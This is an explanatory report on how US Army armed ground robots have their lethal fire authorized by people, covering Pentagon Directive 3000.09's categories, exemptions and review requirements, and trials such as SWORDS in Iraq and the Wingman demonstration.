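# Human authorization of lethal fire on armed US Army ground robots

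## What does it mean for a soldier to authorize a robot's fire?

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a weapon. Soldiers drive it and operate its weapon remotely, usually over a radio link, and software may do part of the work. US Army leaders have said that a person must take part in any decision to kill. How strong that assurance is depends on which part of the decision the person makes, and on whether it rests on a written rule, the robot's design, or an officer's word.

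The Army planned a family of armed ground robots called robotic combat vehicles, or RCVs. Light, medium and heavy versions would scout ahead of crewed armor, guard its flanks and deter ambushes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The light version, which the Army was prepared to lose in combat, would carry self-defense systems, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons. The heavy version would carry a weapon able to defeat any known enemy armored vehicle. Operators would ride nearby in crewed control vehicles. The Army ordered its first eight prototypes in 2020 and later narrowed the plan to a single common chassis. In May 2025, a two-star general told his staff by email that the RCV "will stop development", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.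 An Army source told Breaking Defense that the service did not want to tie itself to one vendor at almost $3 million a vehicle. The Congressional Research Service saw the decision as a change of direction more than an end. It was probably right, because by August the Army was asking industry for a ground robot costing less than $650,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025).

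The main Pentagon policy on autonomy in such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It comes from the office of the under secretary for policy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It binds the whole department, including the Army, the other services and the combatant commands. Congress never enacted the directive, but a Senate bill would write some of its testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had published no new text by early December.

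### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a robot with a machine gun sits behind a bank of earth, its camera pointed at a road. A soldier in a control vehicle some distance behind the robot has a screen and hand controls. A pickup truck comes around a bend. Military writers call the sequence from that moment to a burst of fire the kill chain. They divide it in various ways, but eight steps are enough to show who does what.

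| Step | At the roadside | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The camera sweeps the road | A soldier with a joystick, or software running a set pattern |
| Detect | Something warm is moving at the bend | A soldier or software |
| Identify | It is a pickup with a heavy gun in the bed, not a farmer's truck | Software can propose a label; a soldier can check it against what the unit knows of the area |
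| Select | This truck, and not the one behind it, becomes the target | A soldier or software |
| Authorize | Someone permits fire | Only a person, though the person can give permission in advance |
| Aim | The gun turns and allows for range and speed | A soldier or tracking software |
| Fire | The gun shoots | A soldier pressing a trigger, or software timing the shot |
| Assess | The truck has stopped, or it has not | A soldier or software |

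Software can do most of this without making the gun an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The 2023 directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the shot. The operator must still decide which targets to engage.

The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore depends on whether a person or software selects the target, not on which one fires. The soldier might mark the pickup while it is still passing a parked bus, leaving the software to hold fire until the bus is out of the way and then shoot. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though nobody pressed anything at the moment of firing. If the soldier instead sets the gun to shoot any pickup that comes down the road before dawn, and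 turns to another robot, the weapon is autonomous because software selects the trucks. The gun, the camera and much of the software could be identical in both cases.

In both cases a soldier authorized the fire, in some sense of the word. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, but it has no entry for authorization. Where the policy itself uses the word "authorize", it refers to people who authorize the *use* of a weapon, which can include a commander who approves the gun for the night with no particular truck in mind. "A soldier authorizes the robot's fire" can therefore mean that a soldier chose this truck, which is what most people who hear the phrase will picture, or only that a soldier approved this gun on this road.

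### Driving and firing

Driving is not among the eight steps. A robot might drive itself through miles of forest and then wait for a soldier to select a target. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, discussed the 2012 directive in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He wrote that the policy is concerned with the ability to select and engage targets, and that autonomy in guidance and navigation is irrelevant to it. The 2023 directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however well they drive themselves.

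A crewed vehicle can also carry a weapon that fires autonomously. Allen counted missile defense systems among the autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use, and the directive has a provision for autonomous weapons that defend vehicles with people aboard. A crewed vehicle's defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles by itself fires more autonomously than a gun on a self-driving robot that needs a soldier's authorization to fire.

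The Army's published requirements for its robots have mostly concerned movement. Draft requirements for the light RCV, reported by Defense Daily, called for remote control, waypoint navigation (the vehicle drives itself between points set by the operator) and a leader-follower mode, in which the robot trails a vehicle in front. The August 2025 request kept all of these and added a "sentry mode", which is harder to classify. A robot that watches a road and raises an alarm is searching and detecting, which the directive does not forbid software to do. If it also shot at whatever set off the alarm, it would be an autonomous weapon.

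The Army wants robots that drive themselves in large part to save labor. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) describes a July 2024 exercise in which a platoon ran four robots from two control vehicles and concluded that it needed a third. An Army colonel said the service was using two soldiers for each robot in some cases. In Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), Lieutenant General Robert Rasch asked how to avoid having four operators for a single machine. Better driving software would free some of those soldiers without transferring any of the firing steps to the machine.

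Off-road autonomy has been slow to arrive. After an Army assessment of off-road software in June 2024, one official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The Army has since turned to commercial products. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* describes this effort as "autonomous mobility", with demonstrations due in May 2026. In August, an official told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Army was moving the work onto a different light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. As is often the case in Army news, "autonomy" here refers to driving.

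### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually sorts weapons by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the roadside gun fires at the pickup only after a person has chosen it as the target. With a human *on* the loop, the gun selects and attacks the truck while a soldier watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the gun does the same without supervision. Allen's example of a weapon that needs nobody in the loop was the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that can circle an area for up to nine hours until it detects emissions matching its library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack.

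The directive's categories differ from the "loop" terms, but people often translate between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It pairs "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and "out of the loop" with autonomous weapons, which can "select and engage targets without further intervention" once activated. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is rightly more cautious, calling the first match rough and the second only the closest available.

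Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. An official could therefore truthfully say that a soldier supervises every shot a robot takes, even if the robot is an autonomous weapon.

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to engage its members. A type of tank is not a specific target group, so "any pickup" would not qualify, but "those four pickups" might. It is debatable whether the human is still in the loop when the weapon engages the third of those four trucks. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks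 that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Fire-and-forget missiles are another case where "semi-autonomous" does not fully match "in the loop." Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, but it flies without the operator's help after launch, and the operator may have no way to intervene. This matters for ground robots because the Army meant some of them to carry anti-tank missiles as well as guns.

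The loop phrases also describe how people use a weapon on a given day, while the directive's categories depend on what the weapon can do and what its makers and users intend. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator *on* the loop. Yet according to *Just Security*, its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which is a human *in* the loop. *Just Security* infers that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. That fairly describes practice in the field, but the directive leaves less room for choice than the inference suggests. For purposes of approval, a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous, even if its crews always use the semi-autonomous mode.

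### Two common errors about the directive

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy, "contrary to a number of news reports", does not prohibit developing or using them. Some autonomous weapons have to pass a review by senior officials, and others are exempt.

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The other error is to say that it demands a human in the loop, a phrase that does not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not mean manual control of it. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, saying that no single level of judgment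 suits every weapon and every situation. A soldier approving each target would satisfy the standard. A commander who understands a weapon well and sends it out to choose targets within set limits might also satisfy it in some circumstances.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" from "human operator". This did not loosen the standard, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

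Senior officers have made the same mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. In the CSIS commentary, Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong". Allen also faulted General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which was responsible for modernizing the Army. Murray had said in April 2021 that he drew the line at lethal effects on people, where a human had to be part of the decision, and that he thought this was "well within our current policies". Allen's criticism of Murray seems a little harsh, because the remark can be read as a personal limit that the policy allowed him to set. On that reading Murray was right, but the press report was wrong to present his limit as official department policy.

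Newer assurances need the same careful reading. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on X in March 2026. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) opens with the quotation. Cooper may well hold his forces to that, but the directive does not require him or a successor to do so. An Army office that wanted the roadside gun to choose which trucks to fire on would not need Congress to change a law, but it would ordinarily need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

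## What does Directive 3000.09 require of an armed ground robot?

Most of the rules in Directive 3000.09 apply whether or not a weapon needs senior approval, the directive's best-known requirement. They cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so the Army must follow them even when a soldier selects every target. The 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon publishes its rewrite.

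### Rules for every covered weapon

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive begins by requiring that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under paragraph 1.2.b, people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and their rules of engagement.

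The other rules in 1.2.a are more concrete. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a lieutenant clears the roadside gun to fire on one stretch of road until dawn. If the gun is still tracking a pickup at dawn and has not fired, it must drop the target or get a soldier's permission to continue. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could set a limit as loose as a whole valley for a whole week.

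The weapon must also work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Tests have to allow for "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for a ground robot might mean a jammed radio link, mud on the camera lens or a plywood tank. The glossary lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty code, so the Army has a duty to guard against a decoy tricking a robot into shooting at a bus. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Under the glossary's definition, it does not mean removing all risk by never engaging a target.

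The directive's rules on the screen and hand controls matter most to the soldier in the control vehicle. Both must be easy for trained operators to understand. The display must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, so that a gunner knows whether the gun will fire only when the trigger is pressed or will fire on its own. It must also show the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

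A procedure for switching a function off does not necessarily let an operator stop a shot, so a fire-and-forget missile can satisfy the rule even though nobody can recall it. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If a weapon uses AI, the department's AI principles also apply, and they include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

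Designers must add safety features, tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could result if the weapon hit the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. Tamper protection probably matters more for a robot than for a crewed tank, because the Army was prepared to lose the light RCV in combat and an enemy might recover one.

Section 3 of the directive covers testing, and it applies however the Army buys the robot. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary on the new text, that the coverage of every purchasing route was an addition. He explained that the department has many such routes and the secretary's office oversees some much less than others. The addition matters because the Army has lately turned to cheaper commercial robots.

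Testers must look for unanticipated behavior, repeatedly probe the software's cybersecurity, and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram any AI with new data. Testing continues after the first operational trials because a software update can weaken a safety feature that used to work. For this later testing, the directive describes a weapon as a set of operating states and a matrix of the possible moves between them. A gun's states might be searching, tracking, waiting for the operator, and firing. An update that let the gun go straight from tracking to firing would change the matrix even though the states stayed the same, and the Pentagon's director of testing could order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

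The Army must also certify that it has trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. It must carry out a legal review of any such weapon it buys or modifies, including weapons that need no senior review.

### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits one of four exemptions. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

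Paragraph 1.2.d exempts:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, if they have no mode in which anyone intends them to work as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets in local defense, to intercept attacks that leave little time to react or that come in overwhelming numbers ("time-critical or saturation attacks"). They must be defending an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with people aboard.
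3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous and "operationally deployed".
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel targets.

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It must still meet the rules on design and testing, and the Army must still follow the ordinary procedures for buying weapons. Pentagon purchasing guidance must also require officials to record their finding that a weapon is exempt. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive had no such requirement, so the buying process didn't force anyone to consider whether a weapon needed review.

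The Army could build a prototype that selects its own targets and try it on a range without asking the senior officials, because the reviews are tied to formal development and fielding. For a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the program leaves early technology work. For other programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, which would include a unit taking the prototype to war but not tests, exercises or experiments.

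Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, called it a myth that the directive limits research, prototyping and experimentation (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). He is right about the senior review, but he goes a little too far in writing that nothing in the directive regulates those activities, because its opening section includes design, development and testing in its scope.

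### What the reviewers must verify

The officials work from two lists, which overlap but are not the same.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow that judgment, and careful and lawful use |
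| Limits on engagements | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits; otherwise the weapon stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | The protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |
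| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that developers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training and doctrine are adequate; controls are understandable, show the system's status and have clear on and off procedures |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
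| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

The item on non-targets was new in 2023. Scharre thought it important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target. For the roadside gun, it would mean explaining how the gun would distinguish an armed pickup from a farmer's truck. The item is not repeated in the review before fielding, which is odd because reviewers would have test results by then. The legal review would probably cover the question anyway.

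Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should already be able to do. That is mostly fair, except that reviewers must verify an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and the directive gives them no way to measure it.

### One robot in five configurations

One armed robot can illustrate the sorting rule if its gun and cameras stay the same and only its software and the way soldiers use it change.

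| Configuration | Who or what selects the target | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A gunner finds each target by camera, aims and fires | The gunner | Semi-autonomous, or none | No |
| (b) Software points out and tracks possible targets, a soldier selects one, and software times the shot | The soldier | Semi-autonomous | No |
| (c) A soldier selects one particular tank formation and the robot engages its tanks | The soldier | Semi-autonomous | No |
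| (d) A soldier marks an area and a type of tank, and the robot engages any it finds there | Software | Autonomous | Yes |
| (e) The robot shoots down drones that attack it while a soldier supervises | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |

A remotely operated gun (a) has the least software and is the hardest to classify. It engages only targets that an operator has selected, which fits the opening words of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but an ordinary rifle fits them too. The definition then "includes" weapons with automated tracking, cueing or timing, so the category may well be wider than those. The directive's statement of purpose also mentions armed platforms that are "remotely operated", and Human Rights Watch gives remotely operated armed drones as its example of semi-autonomous weapons.

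However, the same statement of purpose refers to autonomous and semi-autonomous *functions*, and a gun that does nothing without a gunner has none. Horowitz's example of "semi-autonomous" is today's precision-guided weapons, which perform some functions on their own. The directive has no separate category for plain remote control.

The exclusion for unguided munitions does not necessarily cover a robot armed with a machine gun, even though the gun's bullets are unguided. The Phalanx, a Navy Gatling gun that can select and fire at incoming missiles by itself, also fires unguided bullets. Horowitz treats it as an autonomous weapon covered by one of the exemptions, which it would not need if the exclusion applied to every gun that fires such bullets.

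The remotely operated gun needs no senior review on either reading. The readings differ on whether the directive's rules on testing and controls apply to it. There is a reasonable argument that they do not, but an Army office would be wise to follow them, because the gun would need most of those tests anyway. Once the gun has software that tracks targets, it clearly falls under the directive.

A gun whose software cues, tracks and times the shot (b) is semi-autonomous as long as the soldier keeps control of the decision to select targets. The wording is a little ambiguous: software may "identify" potential targets, yet the glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds more like a decision. The change probably makes little difference,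 because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires operator control over the decision to select targets.

It matters more if the gun *could* select its own targets but its crew never lets it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so such a gun fits both definitions. Whether it needs senior review depends on intent. An autonomous mode that crews could use but never do is enough to require review, but dormant code that no crew could switch on probably is not. A theater commander cannot bypass the review later, because combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies such a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

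Selecting a particular formation of tanks (c) counts as selecting targets, because the formation is a "specific target group." Scharre called the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the directive, since it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. The definition does not require the weapon to distinguish the chosen tanks from others. For homing missiles, the directive accepts procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only selected targets when it switches on. A crew might do this by firing only while the formation is alone in a valley.

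The rule on time and area partly covers what happens if the tanks scatter, as in the drone-swarm case that Just Security raised. A robot that can no longer complete the engagement as its operator intended must stop or get new input. But the rule doesn't settle whether the operator intended to attack these tanks wherever they go or only while they stay together. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the weapon then broke the law of war.

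When a soldier tells a robot to engage a type of tank within an area (d), the software selects the target by picking out a particular vehicle. The soldier has not selected anything in the directive's sense, because a type of tank is not a specific target group. The order looks much the same from the control vehicle, where the soldier again names tanks but also draws a boundary. The boundary helps to satisfy the limit on area, but it does not make every tank inside it a selected target.

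None of the exemptions fits this robot, because it is not semi-autonomous, it hunts instead of defending, and its gun is lethal. It needs senior review even if the Army only added the software to a robot it already owned. Reviewers could approve it, but the case for a ground robot would be difficult to make. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank is probably among the hardest weapons to create and test, because of the variety of situations and targets it could encounter. He would expect it to have a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission.

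The gun that shoots down attacking drones (e) also selects its own targets, so it is autonomous even if a soldier watches it closely. It avoids senior review only if it meets every condition of the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Drones are materiel, so the gun meets the condition that its targets be materiel. The soldier must also be able to stop the gun before it does unacceptable damage, which takes more than a video feed. If the gun finishes firing within two seconds, a soldier who needs three seconds to react cannot usefully supervise it, and the Army would have trouble claiming the exemption.

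The gun must also be "defending" the robot, a word the directive does not define. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in February 2023 that the word "is doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies. Because an enemy might attack it, the military could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and the dog could then fight if it wandered near an enemy tank formation. This stretches the text, since a robot sent to look for tanks is plainly not defending itself. But a robot that scouts ahead of crewed armor, as the Army planned for its RCVs, will routinely be near enemy tanks, and the directive does not require it to hold fire until they shoot.

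The exemption covers materiel targets, and Scharre lists vehicles among them. Enemy tanks usually have crews, as Breaking Defense noted, so a robot could select and destroy a tank that was attacking it, killing the crew, and still be within the exemption.

No exemption from senior review covers a robot that selects people themselves as targets. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons requires an operator to select the targets, and the other exemptions apply only to materiel. Even a robot that selected people to dazzle with a bright light would need review, because the exemption for non-lethal force does not cover people. A remotely operated gun needs no senior review if a soldier selects the person it targets. Human Rights Watch objects that reviewers can approve weapons that select people, and wants such weapons banned.

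### What changed in 2023

Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the update brought more clarity than substantial change. That is true of most of the text, but several changes matter for ground robots.

Under the directive, having an autonomous mode is enough for a weapon to require review. Scharre calls this a new clarification and cites the Army's Patriot air-defense system as an example of a weapon with several levels of autonomy. Supervised air defenses are usually exempt, so the rule affects a robot's offensive gun more than air defenses.

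The limit on area is also new, since the 2012 directive limited only the duration of an engagement. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. He is right, though those limits still depend on the commander's intention.

The Army now also needs a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A robot approved to hunt tanks in open desert would probably need another review before hunting them in a city. Scharre called this addition particularly consequential. Kahn pointed to a related rule that a weapon already in service for years needs review if a modification gives it autonomous functions. Both rules suit robots whose software may change much faster than their guns, although the directive does not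 define "substantially".

Another change eased the approval rules for armed robots. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior approval only when they defended installations or platforms with people in them. A robot with a supervised gun that selected incoming drones for itself would therefore have needed approval. The 2023 directive exempts that robot, even when it fires at a single slow drone, whereas the same gun on a crewed vehicle is exempt only for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.

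Without this limit, the Pentagon now has a looser rule for defending a robot than for defending a crewed vehicle. Scharre found the omission interesting but did not explain it, and the directive gives no reason for it. Perhaps the drafters thought that a crew could respond to a slow threat manually, while an empty vehicle has nobody aboard to do so.

The revised directive softened some of the language. Tests and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now they must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider the new wording weaker. It is also more realistic, because no set of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it, but someone must now decide how much confidence is sufficient.

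Human Rights Watch also worries that the definition of "unintended engagement" has become narrower. The 2012 definition covered force that resulted in damage to people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The new one covers force used against such people or objects, which might leave out civilian buildings damaged in an attack on something else. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The criticism seems overstated, since the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

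The revision also dropped the 2012 directive's rule on lost communications.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which disappointed Human Rights Watch. The group complained that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. It prefers "meaningful human control", because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing harm. The revision deleted several uses of the word "control". A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

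The department deliberately left its phrase open. The 2018 US white paper, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes, argued that the right level can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". This is reasonable for a robot's gun, because few people would want a soldier to approve each small movement of the turret as it follows a truck, but many would want a soldier to decide whether the truck is hostile. A single level for the whole weapon would require too much human involvement in moving the turret or too little in judging whether the truck is hostile.

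Horowitz uses the Phalanx to defend the same position. An operator normally controls the gun directly, but if more missiles come in than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic so it can engage them faster. Nobody then approves each shot, but a commander has authorized the gun to protect the ship and an operator has decided that automatic fire is needed. Horowitz argues that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons also lack. The US delegation took a similar position at international talks in March 2026, where, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, it refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

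The Phalanx is a favorable example because almost anything that flies at a warship at high speed during a battle is a threat. A ground robot watching a country road would mostly see harmless traffic. Horowitz accepts, as a rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly where the battlefield is "cleaner". If he is right, the appropriate level of human judgment should usually be higher for a ground robot than for a ship's gun, but the directive does not set a level for either.

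The Congressional Research Service (2026) comes closest to stating a minimum for human judgment. It says someone must study the conditions in which the weapon will fight and decide to send it out, after which the weapon may act on its own. A lieutenant who studies the road and approves the gun for the night would meet that standard, but the directive gives no test for whether that level of judgment was *appropriate*.

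When a weapon goes to senior review, the three officials decide whether it allows appropriate judgment, because they must verify that it does. For an exempt weapon, the decision falls mainly to the Army, which designs the weapon, trains the operators and conducts the legal review. The complaint that nobody knows who decides is therefore only partly right. Leaving the decision to the Army is a minor concern when a gunner selects every target, but a larger one when a gun defends a robot by choosing its own targets, since the Army would be judging its own weapon against an undefined standard.

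## How did soldiers aim and fire the weapons on Army robotic vehicles?

In the Army tests with the fullest public record, a person at a remote station pulled the trigger of the robot's gun. Directive 3000.09 does not require this. It lets software time the shot once an operator has selected the target. A major reason for the practice was the Army's ordinary gunnery drill, which predates the robots. A lesser reason was that the targeting software was not ready to use.

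### SWORDS in Iraq

In 2007 the Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS (special weapons observation remote reconnaissance direct action system) to Iraq. Each was a bomb-disposal robot about three feet high with an M249 light machine gun on top. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* had described the design of the firing control in January 2005. The robot fired only when its operator identified a target on video from its cameras and then pressed a button. Bob Quinn, a manager at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said the only difference from an ordinary soldier was that the weapon was up to half a mile away instead of at his shoulder.

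The robots probably never fired in combat. According to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, all three sat behind sandbags because senior Army leaders thought it unsafe to send them on combat missions. A magazine item, *Gun-toting robots*, adds that their users had orders to keep them in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements." Strange Horizons reported that the Army never let the robots fire a shot, and We Are The Mighty reported in *Robot bombs remote control tanks almost made it to combat* that the Army never authorized their use in combat. Both are popular websites and not strong sources, but their accounts are consistent with what the manufacturer told Magnuson.

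Retellings exaggerated the involuntary movements. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a SWORDS swinging round to aim at American soldiers. The quotation it gave from Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground programs, doesn't mention the gun pointing at anyone: "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Accounts also differ on whether the gun or the whole robot moved, and on whether it happened in Iraq or at a demonstration beforehand.

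Even the mild version was a serious problem. The firing button ensured that only the operator could fire the gun, but it did not keep the gun pointed where the operator left it.

For some years afterwards, armed ground robots appeared mainly in trials and demonstrations. The U.S. Army's *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions* describes a mock hostage rescue in which a robot called MAARS met enemy fire and "fired the machine gun to eliminate the threat". Descriptions of remotely operated guns often leave out the operator in this way.

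Crewed vehicles already had remote weapon stations, powered gun mounts with cameras that a gunner inside the vehicle operates with a screen and hand controls. Engineers at Picatinny Arsenal, the Army's weapons laboratory in New Jersey, developed kits that replaced the cable between gunner and mount with a radio link. In November 2013 they put a remotely operated vehicle called the Ripsaw through a gunnery test normally used to qualify scout crews, which Mobility Engineering Tech's *Killer Robots* describes as a first for an uncrewed ground vehicle.

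### Wingman and the Navy's targeting software

The Army's tank research center began a program called Wingman in fiscal year 2014, which paired two Humvees. One was unmanned and had a machine gun on a remote weapon station. The other, the command vehicle, carried a driver, a commander, the operator of a long-range scout camera, a soldier who drove the robot and a gunner who controlled its weapon. The Army tried a similar arrangement with heavier vehicles at Camp Grayling in Michigan, where a driver and a weapons operator rode in a command post vehicle behind an armed, unmanned M113 personnel carrier, according to TheBlaze's *US Army holds drill that pairs live soldiers with ground robots* (2018).

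Wingman's software for finding and following targets, the Autonomous Remote Engagement System (ARES), came from a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. It grew out of a Navy program for "supervised autonomous" fire. *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's plan. Software on the robot would identify and track targets and calculate where to point the gun. It would then show the operator an image of the target and prompt the operator to authorize fire. Once the operator approved, the software would engage the target by itself.

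An approval would lapse if the software lost track of the target or if firing would have endangered people who were not hostile. The gun would then hold fire until it received a new approval, even if the conditions for firing returned a moment later. For example, if a soldier approved firing on an armed pickup and the software lost it behind a parked bus, the soldier would have to approve it again when it came out on the other side. The directive would not require that second approval, because the soldier had already selected that particular truck, so the planned design was stricter than the policy. The design also allowed an operator to approve an engagement in advance, but Schaefer and colleagues do not explain how long such an approval would last.

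The same document describes ARES itself slightly differently, as a system that would keep the gun pointed at the target while the user adjusted the aim and pulled the trigger. Both versions are semi-autonomous under the directive if the operator selects the target, and the Army could truthfully describe either as human authorization. But a soldier who has already approved a shot must notice a mistake and cancel in time, while a gunner who has yet to pull the trigger can prevent the shot by doing nothing.

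The engineers had a practical reason to let software aim the gun, which was the delay in remote control. Video takes a moment to reach the gunner's screen, and the gunner's corrections take another moment to travel back to the robot, so a gunner following a moving truck by hand is always aiming at where the truck was. Software on the robot avoids this delay and can keep the gun on the truck while the soldier decides whether to shoot. In fiscal year 2016, engineers demonstrated part of this on a stationary crewed platform, where ARES detected and tracked people in daytime video.

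### One shot from camera to trigger

In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines became the first service members to operate the Wingman robot, training and firing for four days at Fort Benning, Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes how they did it in unusual detail.

In a typical engagement on the range, an evaluator exposed a target, and the crew had 50 seconds to engage it. The scout-camera operator spotted the target from the command vehicle and measured the distance with a laser, which put a symbol on the other crew members' maps. The gunner turned the robot's gun towards the target with a hand control, watching video from the gun's own sight. For safety, the designers let only the gunner turn the gun. The commander could watch both video feeds, and the commander and gunner used them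 to identify the target. The commander then authorized the engagement. To fire, the gunner had to arm the weapon, take off the safety and pull the trigger. The gunner disarmed the weapon after the engagement.

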